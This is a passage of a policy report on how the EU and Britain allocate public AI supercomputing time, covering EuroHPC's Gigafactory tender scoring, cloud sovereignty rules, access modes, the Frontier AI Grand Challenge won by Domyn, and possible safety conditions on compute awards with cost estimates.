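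**Partners.** Other companies in a bid may come from approved countries, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China. Together, the partners need average annual turnover above €200 million and experience of building a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. That is a thirtieth of the 150 megawatts that the largest Gigafactories should eventually supply to their computers.

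**Data and operations.** The operator must keep the facility's own data, including logs, in the EU and under the law of an EU country. Staff of the host or the coordinator must run the critical systems from within the EU, and they may not hand core technical work or data processing to companies outside it.

**Software and chips.** EuroHPC says bidders should plan to run the facility on European-controlled software, open-source where possible, within four years of opening. Public payments last for five years, so a consortium could use American software for most of that period. For chips, EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European designs by phase 2.

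**Security.** Operators need a recognised information-security certificate or a dated plan to get one. They also need a plan for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sensitive work, such as defence research, requires stronger protection and physical security. Operators must also screen users, under the oversight of a public governance body.

Some of these security measures would benefit a model's developer by making the model harder for outsiders to steal. That would also improve safety if the model were dangerous, but the measures do not otherwise protect people from the model.

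### How EuroHPC will score the bids

A team of independent experts first gives each bid marks for technical quality (40%), impact (20%) and financial feasibility (40%). A bid that scores below 60 out of 100 overall, or below the minimum on any criterion, is out. The result then counts for half of the final score. The size of the facility and its services count for a quarter, and the price for the remaining quarter. Multiplying the weights gives each criterion's share of the final 100 points:

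| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Price of computing time | 25 |
| Financial feasibility | 20 |
| Technical quality, including security and supply chains | 20 |
| Size | 12.5 |
| Infrastructure and development services (Layers 1 and 2) | 6.25 |
| Ready-made AI services (Layer 3), including safety and compliance tools | 6.25 |
| EU added value, including technological sovereignty | 6 |
| Impact on the European AI sector | 4 |

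Sovereignty counts for more than the 6 points explicitly assigned to EU added value. A bid without an EU-controlled coordinator is ineligible whatever its price, and a bid that earns fewer than 35 of the 60 marks for EU added value fails. Sovereignty also affects the marks for technical quality.

The criterion closest to model safety is "Trust and Regulatory Services", in Layer 3. Evaluators will look for guardrails (software that blocks harmful inputs or outputs), safety compliance tools and ways to audit systems against the AI Act. The same 25 marks cover both these tools and the range and quality of the ready-made models. If evaluators split the marks evenly between the two, safety and compliance tools would be worth about 3 of the final 100 points. A bidder that offered none would lose about as many points as one whose price was 14% above the lowest bid.

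Even a bidder with full marks would only be offering tools to customers. The award criteria do not cover whether customers will use the tools, whether anyone will test a large model for dangerous capabilities before its release, or whether the operator will stop a risky training run. They do require compliance with the AI Act, but the Act applies anyway. The tender is therefore likely to change who runs Europe's largest AI facilities but have little effect on how safely people develop models in them.

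EuroHPC left safety out of its requirements, although procurement is strong enough to cover it. EuroHPC was prepared to reject companies over their ownership and to dictate where their system administrators work, so it could probably also have required operators to keep evidence of safety testing for very large training runs, for example. Some bidders might then have charged more or dropped out, which EuroHPC had reason to avoid with governments still struggling to find the money. A later buyer could choose differently. EuroHPC still has some influence, because it will sign separate contracts for phase 2 and can withhold them from operators that have not met their obligations.

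### Whether American cloud companies will be the main customers

A Gigafactory needs to sell most of its computing time to someone other than the public. Open Future argues that the buyers may well include hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose dominance in Europe the programme is supposed to reduce.

EuroHPC's tender lists hyperscalers as potential anchor customers and allows them to run their part of a facility independently. The services they sell from that part don't have to meet the sovereignty conditions, including the requirement to keep data in the EU, but user screening still covers the whole facility. Microsoft could therefore rent a large part of a Gigafactory and resell the capacity on its own terms.

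The scoring may also favour them. Financial feasibility is worth 20 points, and bidders can improve their case with letters of intent or signed contracts from customers, but few European AI companies can promise to spend hundreds of millions of euros over several years. Open Future also cites the Commission's own impact assessment for a proposed cloud law, which found that European data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster.

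EuroHPC has partly anticipated the problem. A bidder that relies on a few large customers at first must present a credible, time-bound plan to attract a wider range of European ones. Evaluators will consider this under the business model and market strategy criterion, which is worth up to 5 of the final points. But the award criteria set no maximum share for any customer, and the plan will be hard to carry out if European demand doesn't appear. Hyperscalers can also build their own data centres in Europe, so they may not want much space in somebody else's.

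Open Future is right about the risk, especially in phase 1, but nobody can yet say that it will happen. The contracts between the winning consortia and their first customers will be better evidence than anything in the tender.

A Gigafactory full of American customers would be an embarrassment for European sovereignty, but it might be an opportunity for safety. Frontier developers don't need to apply for time on LUMI, but they might use a Gigafactory through a hyperscaler, and a public buyer that had helped finance it could then have some say over how they used it. EuroHPC has already given up part of that influence by exempting anchor customers' services from many of its conditions. It may have had little choice, since a hyperscaler that disliked the terms could rent elsewhere.

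Open Future also objects that the EU is building such large facilities before the demand exists, which would be a problem even if every customer were European. The EU is betting that its researchers and companies will need compute on this scale, and is steering them towards the kinds of AI that require it. If most of them turn out to need small clusters and technical help, the money would have done more good in the AI Factories.

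### Dependence on American chips

EuroHPC's index lists eleven accelerators, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Bidders can propose others if they calculate a score for them, but the first Gigafactories will almost certainly run on American designs. LUMI-AI will too, even though a French company is building it.

This dependence limits what sovereignty terms can achieve. EuroHPC can insist that a European company runs the facility and that no foreign authority can access its data, but it cannot stop the United States from restricting chip exports or attaching conditions to export licences. American export law can continue to apply to a chip after it has left the country, so a European operator's contract with EuroHPC could conflict with the conditions on its hardware.

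American export restrictions pose the greatest danger before the chips are delivered. Once LUMI-AI's chips are in Kajaani, the United States could interfere with spare parts and software updates, but the machine would probably keep working for some time. A Gigafactory has to buy chips twice, for phase 1 and for the expansion, and a change in American policy between the two purchases could leave it at a third of its planned size. EuroHPC asks bidders for letters of intent from suppliers, a plan to comply with export controls, and alternatives in case deliveries fail. It scores these under supply-chain security, which counts for 1.6 of the final 100 points. A letter from Nvidia may be of little use if the United States forbids the sale.

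Relying on American chips weakens the EU's independence more than its power over safety. Nvidia and AMD have no obvious reason to object if a European operator requires safety tests from its users, and the operator can still close an account. Refusing an important American customer would be harder for EuroHPC. A government that relies on the United States for its next 50,000 chips might hesitate to do that, even if its contract allows it.

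### Buying from commercial clouds

Governments also buy a lot of ordinary cloud computing, and the European Commission wants to use that spending as leverage. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% by 2022, according to Commission figures reported by the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech.

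The proposed act would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the minimum for nearly all public contracts, a provider must keep its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. If a foreign company controls the provider, it must also guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government.
- At level 2, the staff who run the service must also be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must take measures to prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
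- At level 3, the provider must be under EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised its home country as meeting certain conditions. One is that the country cannot force a provider to cut off or degrade its service.
- At level 4, there are no exceptions for foreign companies, and the provider must have effective control over all its software.

EU countries would assess the risks and decide which sensitive services, in areas such as health, energy and defence, need more than level 1. Public buyers would also have to consider how much a provider contributes to Europe's technology industry, for example by using European hardware. This could count for at most about 15 of 120 points, so it would usually change the outcome only when bids were close.

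The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it can become law. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of dispute.

If it passes, the act will reach Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have no need of public supercomputers but do want governments as customers.

However, the act's conditions resemble those in the Gigafactory tender. They cover where a provider is, who controls it and how well it protects data, but not which models its customers train or how they test them. A large cloud company could also comply by setting up a separate European service for governments and leaving the rest of its business unchanged, including the data centres where frontier developers train their models. Safety conditions added to the act would probably have the same limitation. They would affect the AI that governments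 buy, which is worthwhile, but a developer could avoid them in everything it sells to other customers.

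## How computing time is shared out

How far a government can steer AI by awarding computing time depends on who may apply, how many hours they can get and what reviewers look for. For the smaller awards, the only review is a check that the applicant is eligible and the project will run.

### How EuroHPC divides a machine

The EU gets a share of a machine's time in proportion to the money it contributed, according to EuroHPC JU (2021). EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts that share at 35% for the smaller machines and up to 50% for larger ones such as LUMI. The countries that paid for the rest award their shares under their own rules.

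EuroHPC's Governing Board, which consists of the Commission, 37 countries and three private members, sets the rules for the EU's share. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps AI work for industrial innovation at 30% of the EU's share and AI work in science at 25%. If EuroHPC applied these ceilings to LUMI alone, companies could get at most about 16 million of its 104 million GPU-hours a year, and AI researchers about 13 million. At least 45% of the EU's share would remain for other supercomputing, such as climate models.

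Since January 2026, countries have also been able to lend spare computing time on their AI Factories to EuroHPC, mainly for start-ups and small firms. The Council of the European Union justified this by citing the "ever-growing demand" for AI computing. But lending is voluntary and doesn't count towards a country's contribution, so a country with a busy machine has little reason to lend much.

AI users apply for the EU's share through four access modes. The award sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

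| Mode | Meant for | Award | Time to use it | How EuroHPC decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, small firms and beginners | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | Eligibility and technical check, first come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms that know supercomputers | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | Technical check, first come, first served | 4 working days |
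| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | Expert panel judges innovation and impact | 2 weeks after a deadline |
| AI for science | Researchers, and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 12 months (6 in 2025) | Peer review by AI and technical experts | 1 month after a deadline |

The Large Scale mode has two deadlines a month, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, so a company should wait about a month at most. All four modes are free for companies that qualify, and others can buy time, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. In return for free time, users agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the work and submit a final report.

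Science-mode time is counted in node-hours, which makes the allocation look smaller than it is. A LUMI node has four accelerators, so 90,000 node-hours are 360,000 GPU-hours. But a start-up can get nearly seven times as much through Large Scale, and get an answer to its application sooner. A university team wanting to repeat the Poro run, which took about 820,000 GPU-hours, would have to use one of EuroHPC's traditional modes, Regular or Extreme Scale Access, or ask one of LUMI's countries for time.

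EuroHPC gives priority to research projects that already have EU funding and to winners of certain European Innovation Council start-up awards, and approves them without further evaluation. This avoids a second review, but the last expert review may be months old and may have assessed whether the project should get funding rather than what it could do with a supercomputer.

The quick modes leave a larger gap in review. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 GPU-hours on chips as fast as the H100 provide about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is tiny for a language model, but training AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP. A small firm could therefore train a substantial biological model in Fast Lane after a check that covers only technical feasibility. To speed up access, EuroHPC has largely given up the owner's chance to question such a project before granting it time. It could send applications in a few sensitive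 fields to an expert and leave the rest on the four-day track.

### The British routes

AIRR has similar tiers. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes to the Bristol machine. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months to researchers from universities, companies and other organisations, and suits first-time users. Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 over three months. The open call offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months.

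UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August. The call uses distributed peer review, an unusual method in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who doesn't submit their reviews.

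UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. It allocates hours to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until the hours run out, using a partial lottery where it needs to choose between proposals of similar merit. Reviewers can rarely tell the twentieth-best proposal from the twenty-fifth, and drawing lots is quicker than trying to rank them. Officials from UKRI and the business and science department make the final decision.

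A fourth route bypasses the open competition. Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, offers AIRR time to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies", according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*. Applicants must do substantial AI research in Britain. The fund has closed its first round and does not say how many hours it offers.

British teams can also apply for the EU's computing time on some of the older EuroHPC machines, because Britain is eligible for those bought before 2020. A team that UKRI refuses may therefore find time on another public machine or a commercial one.

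### A budget in GPU-hours

Isambard-AI has 5,448 accelerators, and a year has 8,760 hours:

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

| Award | GPU-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's year |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 0.04% |
| Open call, minimum | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| Open call, maximum | 1.4 million | 2.9% |
| All awards in the 2026 open call | 8 million | 17% |

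No machine runs every hour of the year, so the computing time available is somewhat less than the theoretical maximum. At 90% of capacity, Isambard-AI would deliver about 43 million GPU-hours a year.

The 8 million hours in the 2026 call could support 160 projects of the minimum size, or five of the maximum size with 1 million hours left over. UKRI therefore has to choose between many small experiments and a few large models, and this choice probably shapes British AI research as much as the list of priority fields does.

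techUK's *UK Government launches AI for Science Strategy* describes 1.4 million GPU-hours as "system takeover capacity". The whole machine would deliver that many in under eleven days. A project that spread them evenly over a year would occupy only 160 chips, which nobody else would notice much. The same award can therefore mean a brief interruption for every other user or a small permanent presence, depending on how the operator schedules it.

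The budget also limits how large a model any one user can train. At 35% utilisation, 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI provide about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the compute used to train TildeOpen and a sixth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Reaching the threshold would take all the computing time in the 2026 call. EuroHPC's largest award to a company, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would provide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on chips as fast as the H100. A project would therefore need an exceptional award to cross the threshold.

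### Peer review

Scientific peer review favours work that specialists already recognise as good. EuroHPC's reviewers judge AI-for-science proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the plan. PRACE, a European supercomputing partnership, ran this kind of review from 2010 until EuroHPC took it over at the end of 2022. Researchers have reason to trust the system because it is familiar and because other scientists, rather than ministers, judge the science.

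The main weakness of EuroHPC's access system is that it is slow. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), Regular Access has two deadlines a year and a four-month review, so a team that just misses a deadline may wait ten months for an answer. For Extreme Scale Access, which has a six-month review, the wait may be a year. The AI for science mode is much faster, with a one-month review.

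Peer review can also favour people who already have compute. UKRI asks applicants to show that they have used GPUs before and that their research cannot progress without more. This is a sensible way to avoid giving a million hours to someone who cannot use them, but it pushes capable newcomers into the Gateway route first.

UKRI's reviewers also assess the ethical issues a project raises and how the team will manage them, so they could mark down a reckless proposal on those grounds. But the reviewers are other applicants, who know about fusion or materials and may not recognise a dangerous AI capability described in a proposal.

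### Priorities set by ministers

Ministers can steer compute more directly by specifying which research fields are eligible. The UK government promised to direct compute towards national goals, and it has named eligible fields in every large AIRR call so far.

The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a pilot open for one week, invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects in four areas: fundamental AI research (especially AI for robots and other physical systems), biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Less than five months later, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours for materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven scientific discovery. This second list dropped defence and added fusion and quantum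 technologies, and the 2026 open call kept it.

None of these lists includes AI safety. A safety researcher could have applied under fundamental AI research in 2025, or presented a new testing method as a software tool for scientific discovery in 2026, but would have competed with projects that fitted the call better. EuroHPC comes a little closer by saying that its science mode focuses on "ethical artificial intelligence", though that phrase could cover fairness or privacy as easily as the control of powerful systems. The strategic sectors it names for its AI Factories include health, finance and cybersecurity, but not AI safety.

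Ministers could probably get more safety research by adding a line about it to the next call for proposals, particularly if they also reserved some computing hours for it. The added line would cost almost nothing to administer. Neither step would make the machine's other users, such as fusion teams, more careful.

### Directors with discretion

A government can also give a programme director a block of computing hours and let that person choose the projects. A good director can decide in days, support an unusual idea that a committee would reject, and take hours back from a project that is not making progress.

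Sovereign AI's direct route has some of these features, although it publishes its criteria, which are relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. The fund's six focus areas include "trust & assurance", the closest thing to AI safety in the published British calls. EuroHPC's Governing Board can also grant a small percentage of computing time without a call. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, in October 2026 the board endorsed time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a detailed digital model of the planet.

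A director with discretion over awards will tend to favour whatever they believe in, which could be very good or very bad for safety. A director who took safety seriously could question each large developer in person and make a second award depend on how the first one went. A director whose minister wanted a national AI champion would feel pressure to skip these checks, and outsiders would find the decisions hard to challenge because there would be no ranking to compare them with. Publishing a short reason for every award would make the decisions easier to challenge, but it would not reduce the pressure on the director.

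### Price

Selling computing time directs it to users with money. EuroHPC charges companies that are too large for its free access modes. Paying customers have a strong reason not to waste hours, and the operator doesn't need a committee to decide whose project is better. But universities and non-profit groups, including those that study AI safety, would lose out because their work seldom earns enough to pay for computing. Selling time also gives the owner no reason to ask what a customer is building.

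Britain uses both price and merit to share out computing time. Under its subsidy rules, free compute may make up only part of a company's total project costs. The limit for feasibility studies and industrial research is 70% for a small firm and 60% for a medium-sized one. For experimental development, the limits are 45% and 35%.

If a GPU-hour is worth £1.50 (an illustrative figure), a small firm that wins 200,000 hours for experimental development receives compute worth £300,000. The whole project must cost at least £300,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ £667,000, so the firm has to find about £367,000 for staff and other expenses. With the maximum award of 1.4 million hours, it would have to find nearly £2.6 million. The rule, which doesn't apply to universities, screens out companies that are not serious, but also serious ones that have not yet raised the money.

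### How allocation goes wrong

Little public evidence shows how well these systems work. EuroHPC's and UKRI's call pages list deadlines and award sizes, but not how many applicants succeed. The contest in which Tilde won its computing hours accepted about 4% of proposals, but it also offered cash and much larger awards than most calls, so its success rate is a poor guide to the others.

An evaluation quoted by the Council of the EU found EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building its infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to it. EuroHPC plainly did open its machines to users, but this finding doesn't show whether the right projects got time on them, and no public audit of either programme seems to have established that.

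Users wait first for an award and then in a queue for free nodes. Tilde waited for both, though it spent some of the thirteen months between the contest's deadline and its main training run on preparation.

A very busy machine makes the second wait worse. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait, measured in job lengths, is

busy fraction ÷ (1 − busy fraction).

In a simple queueing model of a machine that runs one job at a time, the average wait is 2.3 job lengths when the machine is busy 70% of the time and 9 when it is busy 90% of the time. Waits are shorter on a supercomputer with thousands of nodes, because many jobs run side by side, but they still rise steeply as it fills up. Isambard-AI runs at over 90% of capacity. Operators like to publicise such figures as a sign of success, which they are, but the last few percentage points probably make users wait longer.

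**Unused hours.** A machine can be full even when many projects leave awarded hours unused, because the scheduler fills the gaps with other jobs. The share of awarded hours each project has used is a better measure. LUMI's operators track this and cut the allocations of projects that fall behind. UKRI sets usage quotas over a project's lifetime and refuses requests to delay the start significantly. These rules suggest that both have had this problem, but neither publishes how many hours go unused. Free hours also give users little reason to make their software efficient. Poro's 18% utilisation would not show up in how full the machine was or in the share of hours used, because its chips were busy throughout.

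Playground and Fast Lane give start-ups the "free and fast access in a few days" that EuroHPC JU (2025) advertises, but their awards are modest. The largest Fast Lane award can run about 23 accelerators continuously for three months, and Britain's Rapid Access award about nine. Either is enough to adapt an existing model or test a product. A start-up that wants to train a model of TildeOpen's size needs a Large Scale award, which takes only about a month to get. Britain has no equivalent that is always open, so a start-up that missed the July 2026 deadline had to wait for another call or persuade Sovereign AI that it was strategically significant.

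Quick awards in both countries last at most three months. A company that builds its product around free chips may have to stop work or rent chips at short notice if its next application fails. A company that can afford to rent therefore has a reason to do so from the start.

Giving some fields priority leaves fewer hours for the others. Climate science and linguistics are missing from the British list, so a team working on either would have to describe its project as AI for scientific discovery, and many applicants will. The official figures may then show rapid growth in the favoured field even though researchers have mostly just changed the titles of their proposals. Comparing teams' proposals with their later publications would better show how far the priorities had changed their work.

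UKRI can also pause ordinary users' work to make room for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. This would help in a crisis, for instance if the government had to test a dangerous model quickly. If UKRI did it often, the machine would become unreliable for everyone else, and the teams with the best alternatives would leave first.

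## Attaching safety conditions to access

Once a project has won computing time, the supercomputer's owner influences it mainly through the terms of use, which the owner can change much faster than a parliament can change a law. LUMI's operators approved new terms in February 2026, and all users had to accept them by 12 April or lose access. Further changes need only two weeks' notice. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

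The February changes mainly concerned export controls, sanctions and other legal duties. The owner could impose a safety condition in the same way, but it would work only if users would rather accept it than go elsewhere, and if the owner could respond to a breach.

### What users accept today

The current terms of LUMI (2026) let people use the machine only for the purpose for which they received time. The operators or the body awarding the time set that purpose beforehand, for example by approving a research plan. A team that receives time to train a Latvian language model but trains a model of viruses instead breaks the terms, even if its work is legal. The principal investigator, who leads the project, must ensure that each member's identity has been checked and report on progress if asked. Users also promise to follow good research practice and report any breach they notice.

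None of these duties covers what a finished model can do, so the team doesn't have to test the model or warn anyone about it. EuroHPC's reporting and publicity duties don't cover this either, and UKRI's reviewers consider ethical issues only before the award, when there is no model to examine.

LUMI's default publication rule could work against safety. Users must publish their research results, preferably for peer review, unless they have agreed otherwise. This suits almost all research, but a team whose biological model turned out to be dangerous would need an exception to keep it private.

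CSC, which runs LUMI, is stricter about Aitta, a service that lets LUMI users send requests to ready-made AI models. CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use* (2026) forbid every practice that the AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. They also forbid the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as employment, law enforcement and medical devices, even though the Act allows those uses if the provider meets requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A public owner can therefore set stricter conditions than the law does without new legislation.

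### Military and dual use

Supercomputer owners have more experience restricting military research than restricting dangerous AI. At the Leibniz-Rechenzentrum, near Munich, the *Principal Investigator’s Agreement for Access to HPC resources* (2022) has each project's lead researcher personally guarantee not to use the machine for research on certain topics, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, drones and surveillance equipment.

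LUMI relies on export law. The export rules annexed to its terms (LUMI, 2026) treat the machine as a dual-use item, a category that covers goods, software and knowledge with both civil and military uses. Its results can be dual-use too. Users confirm that they are on no sanctions list and will not transfer software, data or expertise to countries under restrictions. They must also follow American export rules, because LUMI's American suppliers wrote those rules into their contracts. The operators must report suspected breaches of export restrictions to Finland's foreign ministry and suspected crimes to the police.

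Export rules control who receives a technology, but they have a large gap. A user of the LUMI supercomputer may not send a model to a sanctioned country, but may usually publish it online, where people in that country can download it. EU export law largely exempts information already in the public domain.

The EU has also relaxed its position on military work. EuroHPC's governing regulation of 2021 directs its supercomputers towards civil applications, but the 2026 Gigafactory tender provides for defence research, with extra security. Britain went further in 2025 by inviting defence and national security projects to apply for AIRR. A blanket ban on military projects is therefore becoming less useful as a safety condition, and owners worried about particular dangers will have to name them, as the Leibniz centre does.

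### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission attached many more conditions to its largest single award of computing time. On 13 February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with EuroHPC and AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs AI competitions. The challenge offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for a year to train a model that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026).

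CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the main terms. A private company had to lead each bid, though universities could join. Participating companies had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants needed experience of building models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the EU's official languages. The winning model must have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design such as a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. The developer must also publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and architecture, and comply with the AI Act. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* adds a commitment to give the wider community access to the model.

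These terms are stricter than those of AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, the 2023–24 contest that Tilde won, which did not require winners to release a model. That contest also required each firm to apply alone, whereas consortia could enter the new one.

Bids closed on 13 April. The European Commission had planned to announce the result in May but announced it on 19 June, in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius, leads EUROPA, with two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, as partners. Domyn builds AI for banks, governments and heavy industry. It easily met the experience requirement, having already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

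The requirement for EU control is harder for outsiders to assess. Domyn, whose backers include the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, declined to give details of its funding, according to Marchandon in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. The Commission was evidently satisfied, but a condition like this is more convincing when the owner publishes its reasons.

The duty to comply with the AI Act may have changed very little, because Domyn would have had to comply anyway. It had also already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Trabucchi in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Including the Act in the terms could still help the Commission, because an owner can withhold computing time sooner than a regulator can finish a case.

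The openness condition probably had more effect. Domyn (2026) describes the company's usual products as proprietary, which gives it a reason to keep its largest model closed. Domyn might have released an open model without the contest, but the Commission at least obtained a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

In June, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that the EUROPA model would be trained from scratch and released within a year. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that by late October the plan was for about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. On 20 October, Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, which has 4 billion parameters and which it trained on 13 trillion tokens using the Italian machine Leonardo. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than TildeOpen. Domyn can therefore run a serious project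 on a EuroHPC machine, but EUROPA will be many times harder.

### How much computing the prize contains

The Commission expressed the prize as a percentage, so its size depends on EuroHPC's total capacity. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted twelve supercomputers it had bought by February, but a few provide most of the AI compute. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, LUMI about 4,600, and Leonardo and Spain's MareNostrum 5 roughly 4,500 each. Including the smaller machines, a reasonable round figure for the total is 40,000.

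At that total, 2.5% is 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 8.8 million GPU-hours over a year. At 35% utilisation this provides

1,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is just above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so public compute alone could bring EUROPA to that threshold. The award equals about fifteen days on all of JUPITER and is eleven times the compute Tilde won in 2024. Domyn reasonably calls it one of the EU's largest awards.

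The real figure could easily be half as large. The Commission offered "up to" 2.5%, and if that means 2.5% of the EU's own share of the machines, the prize is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If Domyn's utilisation were 18%, as Poro's was, the effect would be similar. Domyn will also spend some of the time on experiments and failed runs. But EuroHPC's total will grow when LUMI-AI opens in the second half of 2027, and Domyn can add compute of its own.

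The model's design matters as well. In a mixture of experts, the rule of thumb counts only the parameters that each token actually uses. If EUROPA used a tenth of its 500 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss model Apertus did, the run would take

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is less than half the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which the model would need about 33 trillion training tokens to reach. A model can therefore have as many parameters as the systems the Commission wants to match and still not be subject to the duties the Act reserves for the most capable models.

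Even the full prize is only about a fiftieth of the estimated compute for a 2026 frontier training run. Sharka argues that Europe already has what it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less compute than serving hundreds of millions of users. Training does take less, but the relevant comparison for the model's quality is with other developers' training runs, which will use far more compute than EUROPA's. EUROPA may become one of the best open models in the smaller European languages, but it would need an extraordinary gain in efficiency to outperform the leading general-purpose models.

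### Conditions an owner could add

The AI Act has the most developed list of safety conditions. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice that Domyn signed adds independent external evaluation in many cases. A public owner would add to these requirements by applying them to projects below the systemic-risk threshold. EUROPA, which could end up on either side of that threshold, is an obvious candidate. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that subsidised projects need oversight.

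A pre-release testing condition would require the team to check whether its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The team could do this partly with its own grant. For an award of 1.4 million GPU-hours, 2% would provide 28,000 GPU-hours for tests. The operator would need people who can judge the results, and the owner would have to decide in advance what result should stop a release. Otherwise, a team could report alarming results, publish the model anyway, and still meet the condition.

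Outside evaluation addresses the risk that developers will test their own models too gently. The operator would have to give evaluators an account, computing time and access to the model under a confidentiality agreement. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the owner might have to find and pay them itself. The European Commission has some experience of this. It says its AI Office has sought bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents.

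The operator is mainly responsible for protecting model weights, because they are on its disks during training. LUMI (2026) divides administrators' responsibilities so that no single group controls everything, and keeps their credentials on dedicated servers. Those measures are sensible for a scientific machine, but a valuable or dangerous model would need more, such as encrypted storage and limits on who can copy files out. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte in 16-bit form, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in under fifteen minutes. In EUROPA's case, these protections would help only briefly, since Domyn must publish the weights anyway. Security before release is still worthwhile, because theft would remove the option of withholding a model.

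Incident reporting would probably be the cheapest condition. LUMI's users already have to report stolen credentials and breaches of the terms. The operators could ask them to also report stolen model weights, unexpected dangerous abilities and serious misuse of released models. The operators would need one person responsible for these reports and an agreement about which cases to pass to the authorities. Teams will hide problems if every report loses them computing time, so the owner should punish hiding an incident more severely than the incident itself.

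An owner can also restrict particular subjects. It could add models that design viruses or toxins to a list like the Leibniz centre's, or allow such work only after an expert has reviewed it. Either rule would cover projects too small for a compute threshold to catch. But vaccine research and weapons research can need similar models, so an outright ban would hinder vaccine research, and a review would need specialists.

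### What a developer would accept

A developer that could otherwise buy compute will accept a condition only if complying costs less than the grant saves. The largest award in UKRI's 2026 open call, for example, is 1.4 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour for chips as fast as the H100, it is worth €2.8 million. Prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, and a range of €1.50 to €3 an hour puts the award's value between €2.1 million and €4.2 million.

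The table compares that value with the combined cost of testing, secure storage, incident reports and outside evaluation. The costs are rough guesses, so only the large differences between the columns matter.

| | University | Start-up | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for tests and reports | €60,000 | €80,000 | Already employs them |
| Protecting the weights | €30,000 | €60,000 | Already does so |
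| Outside evaluation | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 or more |
| Delay to release | Little | €400,000 | About €8 million |
| Total | €190,000 | €640,000 | Over €8 million |
| Share of a €2.8 million grant | 7% | 23% | About 300% |

The start-up's cost is for a two-month delay, at €200,000 a month in salaries and other expenses. For the frontier company, the table assumes a one-week delay that wastes 1% of that week's compute spending, at the $50 billion a year OpenAI has committed to. The true cost of delaying a leading product could be much higher.

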